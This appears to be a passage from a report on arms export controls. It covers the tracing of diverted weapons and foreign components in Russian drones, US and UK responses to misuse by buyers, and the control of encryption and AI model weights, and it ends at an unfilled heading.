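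Bulgaria had authorized this sale. The US Army had signed an end-use certificate that named the United States as the end user, and Bulgarian officials confirmed to CAR that the United States had promised not to re-transfer the weapons without Bulgaria's consent. CAR concluded that the United States broke this promise by passing such weapons to Syrian opposition forces. Islamic State may have captured the missile from one of these groups or acquired it when a group changed sides. CAR could not rule out direct supply from Jordan or Turkey.

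The United States had not answered CAR's requests when the study came out, so the case against it rests partly on inference. The United States had also armed Iraqi forces with Soviet-type weapons, and Islamic State might have captured the missile from those forces. But CAR had not seen similar items in Iraqi stocks, and in December 2016 a Syrian rebel group published a photograph of its fighters with a missile from the same lot. The two missiles' serial numbers were only 79 apart.

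Islamic State captured some of these weapons from rebels. In 2016 it released a video of equipment taken from the New Syrian Army, a group that the United States had armed and trained. A crate in the video held Romanian rockets from a lot that Romania had delivered to the US Army in December 2014. Iraqi forces recovered rockets from the same lot in Fallujah.

Saudi Arabia's certificate for a batch of Bulgarian rockets was unusually detailed, more so than the Swiss certificate for the UAE's grenades. It stated that the rockets were for the Saudi land forces and ruled out re-exporting, lending or renting them without written permission. Yet some of the rockets, which Bulgaria shipped in December 2014, also turned up with Islamic State in Ramadi, Fallujah and Mosul.

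Some American re-transfers did not break any promise. In 2002 and 2003, Romania sold rockets and rifles to an American company based on import certificates, which did not ban re-transfer. Investigators need the paperwork as well as the weapon to tell a breach from a lawful re-export.

### Foreign chips in Russian and Iranian weapons

In Ukraine, investigators also trace the parts inside weapons. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), which CAR co-wrote, reports that CAR had documented more than 12,000 components since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. They came from Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons and carried the marks of about 300 manufacturers, 56 of them based in the United States. CAR found no evidence that any of these manufacturers had sold missile or drone parts directly to Iran or North Korea, or to Russia since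 the invasion.

A mass-produced chip usually has no serial number, but it may have a date code, such as 2607 for the seventh week of 2026. These codes show whether a part could have come from stocks Russia built up before the war. In March 2023, Conflict Armament Research first found components made after the invasion. The next month it examined an Iranian Shahed drone containing a voltage converter that was barely three months old.

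In 2026, some foreign parts were still reaching Russian drones within months of being made. *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (Yurchenko, 2026) describes a Ukrainian intelligence report on a jet-powered Geran-4 drone shot down near Kyiv that August. Twelve of its nearly 100 foreign parts had readable dates, seven from 2026, three from 2025 and two from 2024. The newest was a timing chip from March 2026 with markings consistent with those of CTS Corporation, an American company. A diode attributed to Vishay, another American company, and a microcontroller attributed to the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics were both from February.

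Shumlianskyi (2026), in *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology*, gives counts from the wreckage of two recent models:

| Origin of foreign parts | Geran-4, August 2026 | Geran-5, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 76 | 81 |
| China | 10 | 11 |
| Taiwan | 7 | 11 |
| Germany | 3 | 4 |
| Japan | 0 | 5 |
| Switzerland | 1 | 3 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 98 | 115 |

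The American companies included Texas Instruments, Analog Devices and Micron. American companies' share of the parts is above 70% in both drones, while CAR found American brands on a third of the components in Russian missiles and drones up to April 2025. The two figures aren't directly comparable because CAR's covers many kinds of weapon and counts Russian-made parts in the total. A brand also doesn't prove where a chip came from, because many American companies design chips that foreign factories make, and manufacturers have told CAR that some of the parts it found were counterfeit.

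In August 2026 Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, displayed foreign parts from Iskander ballistic missiles and S-400 interceptors, and called the United States the leading source. Livingstone (2026) reports in *US tech found in Russian ballistic missiles* that Russian buyers get such parts through companies in other countries, and can replace those companies almost as fast as governments sanction them.

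Iranian weapons have also turned up in shipments to the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. In 2025 rival Yemeni forces seized 750 tonnes of munitions and equipment in the Red Sea, and CAR documented more than 800 components from the seizures, according to The National (2026). Some missiles were in pieces, with coded labels showing which parts belonged together. The Jerusalem Post reports that the parts came from at least a dozen weapon systems, including ten types of missile.

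### What a trace can establish

Field tracing produces evidence that the original buyer doesn't control. The US Army could not choose which weapons Iraqi police recovered from Islamic State in Ramadi, and Bulgaria told Conflict Armament Research (CAR) what the Army had signed even though the Army stayed silent. But investigators depend on others for access. In Syria, CAR could work only in territory that Kurdish forces held. In Ukraine, it works with the national authorities, who want tighter sanctions and have an interest in publicizing the Western parts found in weapons.

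Investigators also see only a very small sample of the components Russia imports. Vlasiuk told The Kyiv Independent that Russia received roughly 2.2 million imported electronic components in 2025. By the end of September 2026, War & Sanctions' *Foreign components in weapons*, a database run by Ukrainian military intelligence, listed 6,107 components from 208 weapons. Investigators can use a sample this small to show that a supply route exists, but not to estimate how much passes through it.

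The evidence usually comes only after the weapon has harmed people. Daly reports in *Western-Made Parts in Russian Drones* that Ukrainian analysts examined one drone after it had hit Ivano-Frankivsk in March 2026 and killed a National Guardsman and his 15-year-old daughter. The Red Sea seizures are a partial exception, because Yemeni forces intercepted those weapons before the Houthis could fire them.

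Tracing is also much better at revealing diversion than misuse. If investigators find a Bulgarian missile with Islamic State, its location is enough to show that it was diverted, but a misused rifle may never leave the army that bought it. A cartridge case found at a shooting might link the shooting to the army's ammunition, but investigators would still need other evidence to show who fired and why.

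A supplier may not be able to tell what a product is being used for, even if the product stays connected to a network. Yurchenko describes eight Lithuanian SIM cards, activated in 2024, that Ukrainians recovered from Russian drones. A drone can use a mobile network to report its position and stream video. Jonas Ohman, whose organization supports Ukrainian soldiers, says foreign cards help the drones avoid detection because their traffic looks like ordinary mobile communication. The company that issued the cards presumably also had difficulty telling the drones' traffic from that of ordinary customers.

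### What suppliers did when told

Discoveries in war zones have sometimes led suppliers to change their policies, as the grenade found in Syria did for Switzerland. Sweden suspended sales to Venezuela after one discovery, but another had no visible effect on its sales to India. CAR's work on Islamic State also contributed to criminal proceedings, including Belgian police investigations into the supply of bomb components.

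The Eastern European sales to the United States show less sign of change. CAR says it alerted the exporting governments immediately, and they agreed that the United States had diverted the weapons in cases where its certificates barred re-transfer. EU rules required them to consider this record when deciding on later licenses, but not to refuse the sales. CAR had found a diverted Romanian machine gun in Iraq in December 2014. Romania later delivered 7,380 rockets to the US Army in November 2015 and 7,356 more in March 2016, and rockets from both consignments reached Islamic State. Romania may not have known about the machine gun by then, and even if it did, refusing its most powerful ally would have been awkward.

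Component makers mostly reply that they obeyed the law and don't know what happened. STMicroelectronics and Vishay gave Yurchenko general statements about compliance without explaining the parts in the Geran-4, and CTS did not respond. The chipmaker Nexperia said it could not determine how its products reached Russia, according to Kyiv Post's *EU-Made Parts Found in Killer Russian Drones Despite Sanctions*. Another European manufacturer told CAR that it sells unnumbered parts through many distributors and can't trace them after that. Manufacturers and governments often reply that a part needed no license when the company sold it, so there may have been no end-use promise to break.

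These replies are plausible, but manufacturers can still act. Between February 2022 and April 2025, CAR sent more than 1,500 trace requests about weapons recovered in Ukraine, and hundreds of supply chains led back to a handful of large distributors. In one case, a European company had legally sold parts to a Hong Kong distributor, and some ended up in North Korean missiles. The distributor's listed customers were three Chinese wholesalers, one of which had taken part in trade shows with North Korea since at least 2009. A manufacturer can refuse to supply a distributor that sells to such customers.

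Governments have responded by changing what exporters must look out for. The G7 countries and the EU maintain a list of goods that Russia's arms industry particularly wants, including many that export-control officials paid little attention to before the war. When CAR compared the February 2024 version with the parts in three types of weapon, it found that the list covered more than 90% of the parts.

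The restrictions have had some effect. In a Russian Kh-69 cruise missile recovered in August 2024, Russian companies had made 29% of the parts dated 2021, but 94% of those dated 2024. This is a single missile, and in other weapons Russia has switched to Chinese suppliers. By May 2026, Chinese parts made up 65% of the foreign electronics identified in the older Geran-2 drone. According to Hayes, JSC Morion, a sanctioned Russian maker of missile components, was still importing parts from Europe and North America through a company in China.

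American penalties for supplying Russia have been small. YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026) cites a law firm that counted six corporate penalties since January 2025, totaling $5.6 million, for exports to Russia. Over the same period, the Commerce Department fined one company, Applied Materials, $252 million for exports to China. The department also went more than a year without adding any company to its Entity List. In November 2026 it added seven, accusing them of diverting advanced computing chips.

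## Misuse of weapons by the government that was allowed to have them

The United States learned of possible misuse by an authorized buyer when the Guatemalan jeeps circled its embassy. A supplier in that position still has to decide whether the use was wrong, and the buyer will nearly always say it wasn't.

### What US law counts as misuse

The Arms Export Control Act lists "legitimate self-defense" among the purposes it allows for American weapons sold abroad, and a government at war can usually claim that purpose unless its transfer agreement sets narrower limits. In June 1981, Israel used American-made F-16s to bomb a nuclear reactor near Baghdad and called the raid self-defense. The United States joined the rest of the UN Security Council in condemning it. The Reagan administration told Congress that Israel might have violated its agreement, held back some F-16s for about two months,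 and then delivered them without deciding whether Israel had violated it.

The general list also deals mostly with why a government fights and very little with how it fights. A pilot who bombs a crowded market during a defensive war may have committed a war crime, but it isn't obvious that his government has used the bomb for a purpose other than self-defense. GAO's *Yemen* (2022) found that Defense Department policy tells embassy staff to report any sign that recipients are using American weapons against anything other than legitimate military targets. But neither the Defense Department nor the State Department had defined "misuse", and officials from both said that using the weapons in a way that harms civilians would not necessarily count.

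State Department officials told GAO in its 2025 audit that deciding whether a violation is substantial, which would make the buyer lose its eligibility, is subjective. As examples of what they might consider, they listed harm to the United States, the effect on foreign relations, the security of the technology and the buyer's earlier violations, but not harm to civilians.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Defense Articles and Services Supplied to Foreign Recipients* reports that neither the president nor Congress had made a finding that triggers the act's penalties since a major revision of the law in 1976. Presidents can delay deliveries or refuse new orders without such a finding, and the United States has done one or both to Argentina, Israel, Indonesia and Turkey.

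The Leahy laws, named after the senator who sponsored the first of them in 1997, apply to units of foreign security forces rather than whole countries. They bar American assistance to a unit if the US government has credible information that the unit committed a gross violation of human rights, such as torture, rape or extrajudicial killing. Officials check a unit's record before it receives training or equipment. A barred unit can qualify again if its government takes effective steps to bring the people responsible to justice. The bar applies whether or not the unit used American weapons, so officials don't have to trace the weapons to their source.

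These laws cover assistance that the United States pays for but not weapons that a foreign government buys with its own money, which is a large gap. They are also hard to apply to shells and bombs that any unit in an army might receive. Even a unit found to have committed violations can keep its assistance. In April 2024, the State Department said that five Israeli units had committed gross violations before the war in Gaza. It accepted that Israel had dealt adequately with four of the cases, and in August it said the same about the fifth, so none of the units lost American assistance.

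### The embargo on Turkey and the cluster munitions ban

In July 1974, officers backed by the military government in Athens overthrew the president of Cyprus. Turkey invaded five days later, and by mid-August it held more than a third of the island. Its forces used weapons that the United States had supplied for self-defense and for Turkey's role in NATO. Turkey argued that a 1960 treaty gave it the right to intervene.

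President Ford wanted to keep supplying Turkey with arms and twice vetoed a cutoff passed by Congress before accepting a version that took effect in February 1975. That July, after the House refused to lift the embargo, Turkey took control of American installations on its territory and halted their work, which included tracking Soviet missile tests. Congress relaxed the embargo within months and repealed it in 1978, at President Carter's urging.

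Turkish troops have never left Cyprus. The embargo made it harder for Turkey to maintain its American equipment, but also gave it a reason to build up its own arms industry. The embargo did show that Congress could punish an ally for using American arms for a purpose that wasn't allowed, even over the president's objections, but Congress has not imposed a comparable penalty for such misuse by an ally since.

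The second penalty was much narrower. Israel had agreed in the 1970s to use American cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets over a wide area, only against clearly defined military targets. After Israel invaded Lebanon in June 1982, reports emerged that it had used them in populated areas. The Reagan administration told Congress that a substantial violation might have occurred and suspended shipments of cluster munitions, but continued to ship other arms. The suspension lasted until 1988.

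The United States stopped supplying Israel with cluster munitions for six years, but Israel still had its existing stocks and later made its own. In 2006 it fired large numbers of American and Israeli cluster munitions into southern Lebanon. The State Department told Congress in January 2007 that Israel might again have broken its agreements. Congress then stopped nearly all cluster munition exports by requiring that no more than 1% of the bomblets fail to explode. That rule is much easier to enforce than the old agreements because an official can apply it before shipment without knowing where the buyer will fire the weapon.

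### Air strikes in Yemen

In 2015 a coalition led by Saudi Arabia began bombing Yemen to restore the internationally recognized government, which the Houthis had driven from the capital. The United States provided Saudi Arabia and the UAE with at least $54.6 billion in military support from fiscal years 2015 through 2021. The two countries paid for most of this support themselves, which put that portion outside the Leahy laws. According to Senator Warren's office, coalition strikes killed nearly 15,000 civilians, including 40 children on a school bus in 2018, and some of the strikes reportedly used American weapons.

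When GAO asked, neither the Defense Department nor the State Department could give an example of a report or investigation into whether Saudi Arabia or the UAE had used American equipment for unauthorized purposes over those seven years. Yet both departments had looked into alleged transfers of equipment. Officials checked whether the UAE had passed armored vehicles to its partners in Yemen without permission. They also investigated two anti-tank missiles that Saudi Arabia had allegedly dropped by air and lost control of. State Department officials said they had investigated every allegation of an unauthorized transfer in Yemen. The war and the buyers were the same, so the difference seems to depend on whether the alleged breach was misuse or transfer.

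WTOP's *GAO no sign US tracked if its aid was used in Yemen* (2022) reports that officials at US Central Command did not know how embassy staff investigating the use of American weapons would get the information they needed to tell what the coalition had hit with them. The State Department disputed GAO's conclusion and said it had supplied documents showing its oversight. GAO replied that the documents did not change its view.

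The terms of the sales were also too vague to help prevent misuse. In February 2021, President Biden announced that the United States would end its support for offensive operations in Yemen. The State Department paused two sales of munitions to Saudi Arabia, but that November it approved a sale of air-to-air missiles, which can shoot down incoming drones but cannot hit targets on the ground. Offensive and defensive uses are easy to separate for a missile that can do only one of the two, but State Department officials had no specific definition of an offensive or defensive weapon to apply to other equipment. American military staff in Saudi Arabia said everything they sold had to be for defensive purposes, but could not define defensive equipment when GAO asked.

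American officials also followed the work of the coalition's own investigators, whom a State Department adviser had helped organize. By March 2021 the investigators had completed 219 inquiries and presented 48 of them at press briefings. They found the coalition responsible for civilian casualties in eight cases and for damage to civilian property in four. Their findings may have been right about each strike, but the investigators came from the countries doing the bombing.

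In 2023 the State Department introduced a procedure that makes officials responsible for looking into reports that a foreign force may have harmed civilians with American weapons. They first establish whether an American weapon was involved, then assess possible violations, and then decide on a response.

### The British rulings on Saudi Arabia

Britain also sold aircraft and bombs to Saudi Arabia. Its licensing criteria forbid an export if there is a clear risk that the items might be used in a serious violation of international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians and others in war. Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT), a British pressure group, sued, arguing that ministers had ignored this rule.

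In June 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled that the government had acted unlawfully because ministers had not tried to decide whether the coalition had broken humanitarian law. The judges held that ministers could not rationally assess the future risk without doing so. The court told them to make the decisions again, but did not order them to stop exports. For about a year, ministers granted no new licenses to Saudi Arabia for arms that might be used in Yemen. They resumed licensing in July 2020, after concluding that any violations were isolated incidents. CAAT sued again, and in June 2023 the High Court found that the government had been entitled to reach this conclusion.

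The first case forced the government to answer a question it had avoided, and the second showed that a court would do little about the answer. CAAT's *Dead Letter* (2026) argues that the licensing system is rigged to support conclusions reached in advance. The resumption of sales is consistent with that view but doesn't prove it. The High Court heard some of the evidence in secret, so outsiders can't fully check the government's reasoning.

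### US assurances over Gaza

In February 2024, during Israel's war in Gaza, President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 20 (NSM-20). It required countries receiving American arms to promise in writing to follow international humanitarian law when using them and not to arbitrarily obstruct US-supported humanitarian aid. This promise covered how a buyer fights, which the existing condition of "legitimate self-defense" largely leaves open. Countries already at war had to give their promises within weeks, and the administration had to report to Congress on whether those countries were keeping them.

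The May 2024 report, as The Intercept's *The State Department Isn't Telling Congress* recounts, found it "reasonable to assess" that Israel had sometimes used American arms in ways inconsistent with international law. It added that wartime conditions made individual cases hard to attribute. The administration nevertheless accepted Israel's assurances as credible and reliable, so transfers could continue. Human rights groups called for suspensions, while Israel rejected the accusations.

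The administration had therefore come close to saying that Israel had broken its promise, without identifying a strike that broke it. American officials could not investigate freely in Gaza, and Israel had not given them full information. A buyer that withholds its records can thus benefit from the doubt this creates.

Biden did hold back one shipment that month, mainly of 2,000-pound bombs, because he feared Israel would use them in the crowded city of Rafah. He didn't need a finding under NSM-20 to do this, since existing law gives a president several ways to alter or end arms sales (Congressional Research Service, 2024). President Trump released the bombs in January 2025 and withdrew NSM-20 the following month. He could cancel the memorandum without asking Congress because it was a presidential policy rather than a statute.

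### Britain's suspension and the F-35 exception

British officials began reviewing every license for military exports to Israel two days after the Hamas attacks of October 7, 2023. *The King (on the application of Al-Haq)* (Males and Steyn, 2025), a High Court judgment on the resulting policy, describes how a separate team collected reports from aid organizations, the media and the Israeli government. The facts of many incidents were disputed, there was deliberate misinformation, and Israel shared only some of what it knew.

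Until June 2024, the officials judged that Israel was committed to complying with humanitarian law. In July they changed their minds, mainly because of Israel's treatment of detainees and the war's effects on civilians, including damage to water and sanitation. They also had concerns about the fighting itself. They needed only to judge how Israel was behaving and infer the risk that it would misuse British equipment, without showing that a British part had helped to destroy a particular building. Foreign Secretary David Lammy advised that he could only conclude that there was a clear risk.

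The legal tests in use at the time differed a great deal in how much a supplier had to know:

| Rule | What the supplier must establish | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Arms Export Control Act (US) | The buyer has substantially violated its agreement | The buyer loses eligibility, subject to a waiver |
| Leahy laws (US) | There is credible information that a unit committed a gross violation of human rights | The unit receives no American assistance |
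| Licensing criteria (UK) | There is a clear risk that the items might be used in a serious violation of humanitarian law | No license |
| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 6 | The state knows that the arms would be used in genocide or other listed crimes | No authorization |

On September 2, 2024, the British government suspended about 30 of its roughly 350 export licenses for Israel, those covering items that might be used in Gaza. It made an exception for the F-35, an American-led combat aircraft for which Britain supplies ejection seats, tail sections and other critical parts. Many of these parts go into a global pool of spares that every F-35 operator, including Israel, can draw on. Britain stopped sending parts it could identify as meant for Israel, but it generally could not tell who would receive a part from the pool. The defense secretary advised that ending supplies to the pool would disrupt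 the whole program, damage NATO and have a profound effect on international peace and security.

Ministers had accepted that there was a clear risk but still let the exports go ahead. They relied on a provision that allows "specific measures" outside the normal criteria. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Lammy (2025) argued that this was also consistent with the Arms Trade Treaty. In his view, Article 6 applies only if a government actually knows that its exports would be used in the listed crimes. He wrote that the government knew of no possible breach linked to the "limited evidence of F-35 use in Gaza". He added that Article 7 allows a government to weigh the risk against an export's benefits for peace and security.

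CAAT's *UK arms export licensing system* (2026) maintains that Israel used F-35s intensively in Gaza, including to drop 2,000-pound bombs on heavily populated areas. Whether or not this is right, a test of a supplier's actual knowledge is easier to pass the less the supplier finds out about how its parts are used.

Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organization, sued the British government in December 2023, and its case became a challenge to the F-35 exception. In June 2025, the High Court refused it permission to proceed. The International Bar Association's *UK court rules supply of fighter jet parts to Israel is lawful* quotes the judges as saying that such a sensitive and political issue was for the executive to decide, which answers to Parliament and the voters.

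In *The King on the application of Al-Haq* (2025), the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal on November 12. Two of the three remaining grounds failed because ministers had not claimed to be applying the licensing criteria when they made the exception. The government won partly because it had openly set the criteria aside, whereas it lost over Yemen in 2019 because it said it was following its criteria and had skipped a necessary step.

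GLAN, a legal organization that backed Al-Haq, says in *Court of Appeal refuses challenge to F-35 exports* that the exception cannot be challenged further in the courts. It also stresses that the judges never ruled the exception compatible with humanitarian law, only that the question was not for them to decide.

### What happened after the suspension

Most of the suspended licenses had expired by January 2026, and ministers were refusing new applications on the same basis, according to *Arms Export Licences* (2026) in Hansard, Parliament's official record. In September 2026, the UK government's *Foreign Secretary Oral Statement on Israel-Palestine* added a second ground for refusal. Britain now considered Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory unlawful and would reject exports that materially contributed to it.

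Eichner (2026), in *UK nearly triples blocked arms export licences to Israel as policy tightens*, reports that suspended licenses and refused applications totaled more than 80 by late that month. Prager (2026), in *UK's new Israel sanctions haven't suspended any weapons transfers*, points out that no license had been suspended or revoked as a result of the new policy. Both can be true, because most of the 80 were refusals that had built up since 2024. The F-35 exception remained. Emily Thornberry, chair of the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee, suggested marking British parts as not intended for Israeli aircraft, as she said the Dutch do.

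Britain appears to have done little to check whether Israel kept its existing promises. In May 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the government had assessed Israel's compliance with British end-use restrictions and recorded any breaches. In reply, the trade minister described the checks made before licensing and said that licenses stayed under review, but did not mention any assessment of compliance or any recorded breach (Bryant 2026, *Arms Trade*).

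CAAT gives an example of what such an assessment might have examined. Britain had licensed the export of drone components to Israel on the understanding that they would then go to Romania, but they stayed in Israel. The Israeli arms company Elbit said in April 2026 that it would re-export them, but in July British ministers still could not confirm that it had.

### Why suppliers hold back, and when they act

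Governments give several reasons for continuing to supply a buyer accused of misuse, including the value of the alliance. This concern has some basis, since the United States lost the use of intelligence sites during the Cold War as a result of the Turkish embargo. CAAT answers that criteria which ministers can drop whenever an ally matters enough will fail in the cases with the most at stake. Britain's F-35 decision supports this, because the government applied its rule to licenses it could suspend with moderate consequences but set it aside for the program it considered vital.

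Another reason to keep selling is **influence**. From October 2018, American air force officials held quarterly seminars for Saudi officers on reducing civilian harm, and more than 100 people attended one in March 2021. A supplier that stops selling may lose this access. Human Rights Watch's *US government watchdog finds flawed weapons monitoring Yemen* (2022) argues that successive administrations used this reasoning to keep selling while probably not doing enough to prevent abuses. GAO found that the Defense Department had not fully measured whether its advice and training reduced harm to civilians, so the department could not show that the seminars had saved lives, though they may have.

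Governments also warn that rival suppliers will step in. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, President Trump said that canceling Saudi arms contracts would benefit Russia and China. The warning is plausible for bombs and rifles, but less convincing for an air force built around American jets, which needs American spare parts to keep flying and would take many years to replace its fleet. Turkey and Israel found a slower way around American restrictions by making more of their own weapons.

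Uncertain facts are an obstacle if the supplier has to prove a particular breach, especially since routine monitoring checks who holds the weapons rather than how they are used. CAAT complains that Britain demands almost absolute proof before it will act, and wants a more precautionary approach. Britain's suspension in 2024 suggests that such an approach is workable. Britain had no better access to Gaza than the United States did, but its criteria were based on future risk, so officials could act on a pattern of conduct.

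Suppliers had other advantages in the cases where they acted. Nobody disputed that Turkey had invaded Cyprus with American weapons, and Congress was willing to overrule a reluctant president. Israel had accepted written limits on cluster munitions, so American officials in 1982 didn't have to argue about the meaning of self-defense. Britain had a new government in 2024 and a lawsuit pending against its export policy. There are too few cases to tell which of these advantages mattered most, but what the supplier stood to lose probably mattered in every case. The two narrow measures, on cluster munitions and British licenses, each lasted for years, while the broad one against Turkey began to weaken within months of Turkey's retaliation.

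## Export controls on software, encryption and AI models

Inspectors and arms tracers rely on the fact that a weapon can be in only one place at a time. If a depot commander sells forty rifles, an inventory will show that they are missing. An inventory won't show that an engineer has emailed a design file to a stranger, because the original stays on the company's server.

An intangible technology transfer is the export of software or know-how by download, email, remote access or instruction rather than by shipment. Customs officers don't see these exports leave, and copies of software usually have no serial numbers to tell them apart. The supplier can't recall the software either, because it can't confirm that the recipient has deleted every copy. Even an AI model with a trillion weights fits on a portable drive, since at one byte per weight it takes up about a terabyte.

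### Deemed exports and audits

Under US rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A chip company in Texas may therefore need a license to show certain designs to a Chinese engineer in its own office, unless the engineer is a US permanent resident.

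How these controls apply depends heavily on what counts as a "release". As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, BIS, the Commerce Department's export bureau, said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item or having potential access to technology is not necessarily a release. Handing over source code, the instructions a programmer writes, is a release. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the version a computer runs, although a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

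Regulators can't watch these transfers happen, so they depend heavily on the exporter's own records. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, writes that enforcement requires specialized audits using digital forensics. An auditor might compare a list of controlled files with download logs, email attachments and the nationalities of the staff who could open them. American employers who sponsor foreign workers for certain skilled visas must also state whether the job will require an export license. An audit can establish much less at a firm that keeps no logs, and Brockmann notes that some companies and researchers may not realize they are exporters.

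Company records can also show what an exporter knew. Cadence, the chip-design software company that supplied a Chinese military university, admitted to conduct that included 61 violations. Miller & Chevalier report that some exports went to a related organization after Cadence's lawyers had noticed the warning signs about the first customer and worked to drop it.

### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War its main users were armies, diplomats and spies, and the United States put it on the same munitions list as missiles and tanks, so exporters needed a State Department license. By the early 1990s banks and software companies wanted encryption too, but the government made it easy to export mass-market software only if the keys were weak, generally 40 bits long.

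A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and a computer can try them all. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used this method to break a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's web browser. The search took about eight days on a network of borrowed machines. The version for American customers had 128-bit keys, which would have taken 2⁸⁸ times as long to search.

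US export rules treated the same code differently on paper and on disk. In 1994 the State Department decided that Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* needed no export license, but that a floppy disk containing source code from the book did. Supporters of PGP, an email encryption program, later took advantage of this by exporting its source code as printed books, which volunteers in Europe scanned back into a computer.

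Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish his encryption method, Snuffle. The State Department told him that it was a munition and that he needed a license. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that the license requirement was a prior restraint, meaning censorship before publication, which the US Constitution almost always forbids. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and in December of that year that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional.

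By then President Clinton had ordered commercial encryption moved to the Commerce Department's dual-use controls. The move took effect at the end of 1996, but exporters still needed licenses for strong encryption. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they committed to developing "key recovery", which would give the authorities a way to obtain keys. Bernstein challenged the new rules and won again in 1997. An appeals court upheld that ruling two to one in May 1999, then withdrew its opinion so a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, and the case ended in 2003 without a final decision on whether the controls were constitutional.

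In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed companies to export encryption of any strength to private customers in nearly every country after a one-time technical review. Companies could also export retail products to foreign governments. Programmers could post encryption source code online if they told the US government where it was. Exports to countries the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism remained prohibited.

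Encryption is still controlled, but most exporters now comply mainly by classifying their products and, for many ordinary ones, sending BIS a yearly list. More sensitive products, such as some network equipment and code-breaking tools, need a formal classification from BIS and in some cases regular sales reports. Some also need a license if the customer is a government outside a group of close partners. Exporters must still screen customers against the Entity List and other lists of barred parties. In 2021 BIS dropped the notice requirement for public source code that uses standard encryption methods.

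### Failure or delay

Many people regard the encryption controls as a failure. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. William Reinsch ran the Commerce Department's export controls when the department took over encryption. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he lists encryption among the technologies for which strict American controls encouraged buyers to look elsewhere and other countries to develop alternatives. The weak keys also did lasting damage to security. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick some browsers and websites into using the old export-strength encryption.

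The argument for the controls is that they delayed the spread of strong encryption. A foreign army could always write its own, but most people use whatever comes with their software, and for several years people outside the United States who used American browsers mostly got keys that an intelligence agency could break. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, concluded in 1996 that the controls had helped to cause this delay, but still recommended relaxing them in steps.

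The controls probably did delay the spread of encryption, but it's hard to say how much the delay helped, because the agencies that benefited don't disclose what they were able to read. The delay came from restraining American companies that sold mass-market products and had a lot to lose. The controls did little to stop volunteers with scanners. They also gave the government no way to see what recipients did with the software, and the remaining rules still focus on who the customer is.

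### When existing lists cover AI

Most export control lists were written for machines, materials and conventional software. According to SIPRI's analysis, they can still cover parts of an AI system, as either software or technology.

An export control list may name a piece of software and describe it by technical parameters. Otherwise, software is generally controlled only if it has been "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a controlled item. A program written to steer a particular guided missile would be controlled, but a general image classifier probably would not, even if a missile maker found it useful. Governments interpret this phrase differently, so the same program may need a license in one country but not in another.

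Technology means specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. It can include blueprints, formulas and models, and so conceivably training data and trained AI models. The control applies only if the information is "required" to reach or exceed the controlled performance of a listed item, not if it is merely helpful.

Brockmann suggests looking for signs of purpose at each stage of building an AI system. Basic learning algorithms have so many applications that they would rarely meet the "required" test. Raw data also has many uses, but it becomes more specific as people select and label it for a task. Suppose a company collects thousands of radar images, labels the warships in them, and trains a model to pick out ships for an anti-ship missile. The labeled images and the finished model have a much stronger connection to the weapon than the learning algorithm, which may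 be a standard textbook method. Many arms makers prepare or commission their own data, which makes such cases easier to classify.

The controls also generally exempt basic scientific research and anything in the public domain. A developer that publishes its model weights for anyone to download may therefore have put them outside the control lists, even though it has also given up any practical means of controlling them.

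Catch-all controls can reach unlisted software and technology. They cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and may also cover military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. These rules depend on the end use, so they suit general-purpose AI better than control lists do. But most countries are not under a UN arms embargo, and states haven't agreed on which military uses of AI deserve special restrictions. Brockmann proposes that governments define such uses, perhaps including fully autonomous weapons, and extend military end-use controls to more high-risk destinations. He also warns that trying to control every widely applicable model would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

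### The 2025 control on model weights

The United States tried a different approach in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, covered chips and also put the weights of certain advanced models on the dual-use list under a new number, ECCN 4E091. (Exporters use an item's ECCN to look up which controls apply to it.) According to the law firm King & Spalding, exporters would have needed a license to send such weights anywhere in the world. The control covered closed-weight models, whose weights the developer has not published, if they were trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. It also covered some weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology.

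The cloud customer in the earlier example, whose 1,000 chips performed about 10²⁴ operations in a month, would need about 100,000 chips to reach the threshold in the same time. The threshold is easier to apply than "specially designed" or "required", because a developer should know roughly how much computing it used. But the amount of computing used in training is a poor guide to what a model can do or what a customer wants it for.

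Companies were to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from May 15, 2025, but the Trump administration told BIS officials not to enforce it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. GAO found that the Commerce Department had only begun the process of rescinding the rule, so it stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a new rule, in force since November 19, 2026, removed ECCN 4E091, the control on model weights, and most of the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS never enforced the control on weights, so there is no record of how it would have worked.

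### The June 2026 directive

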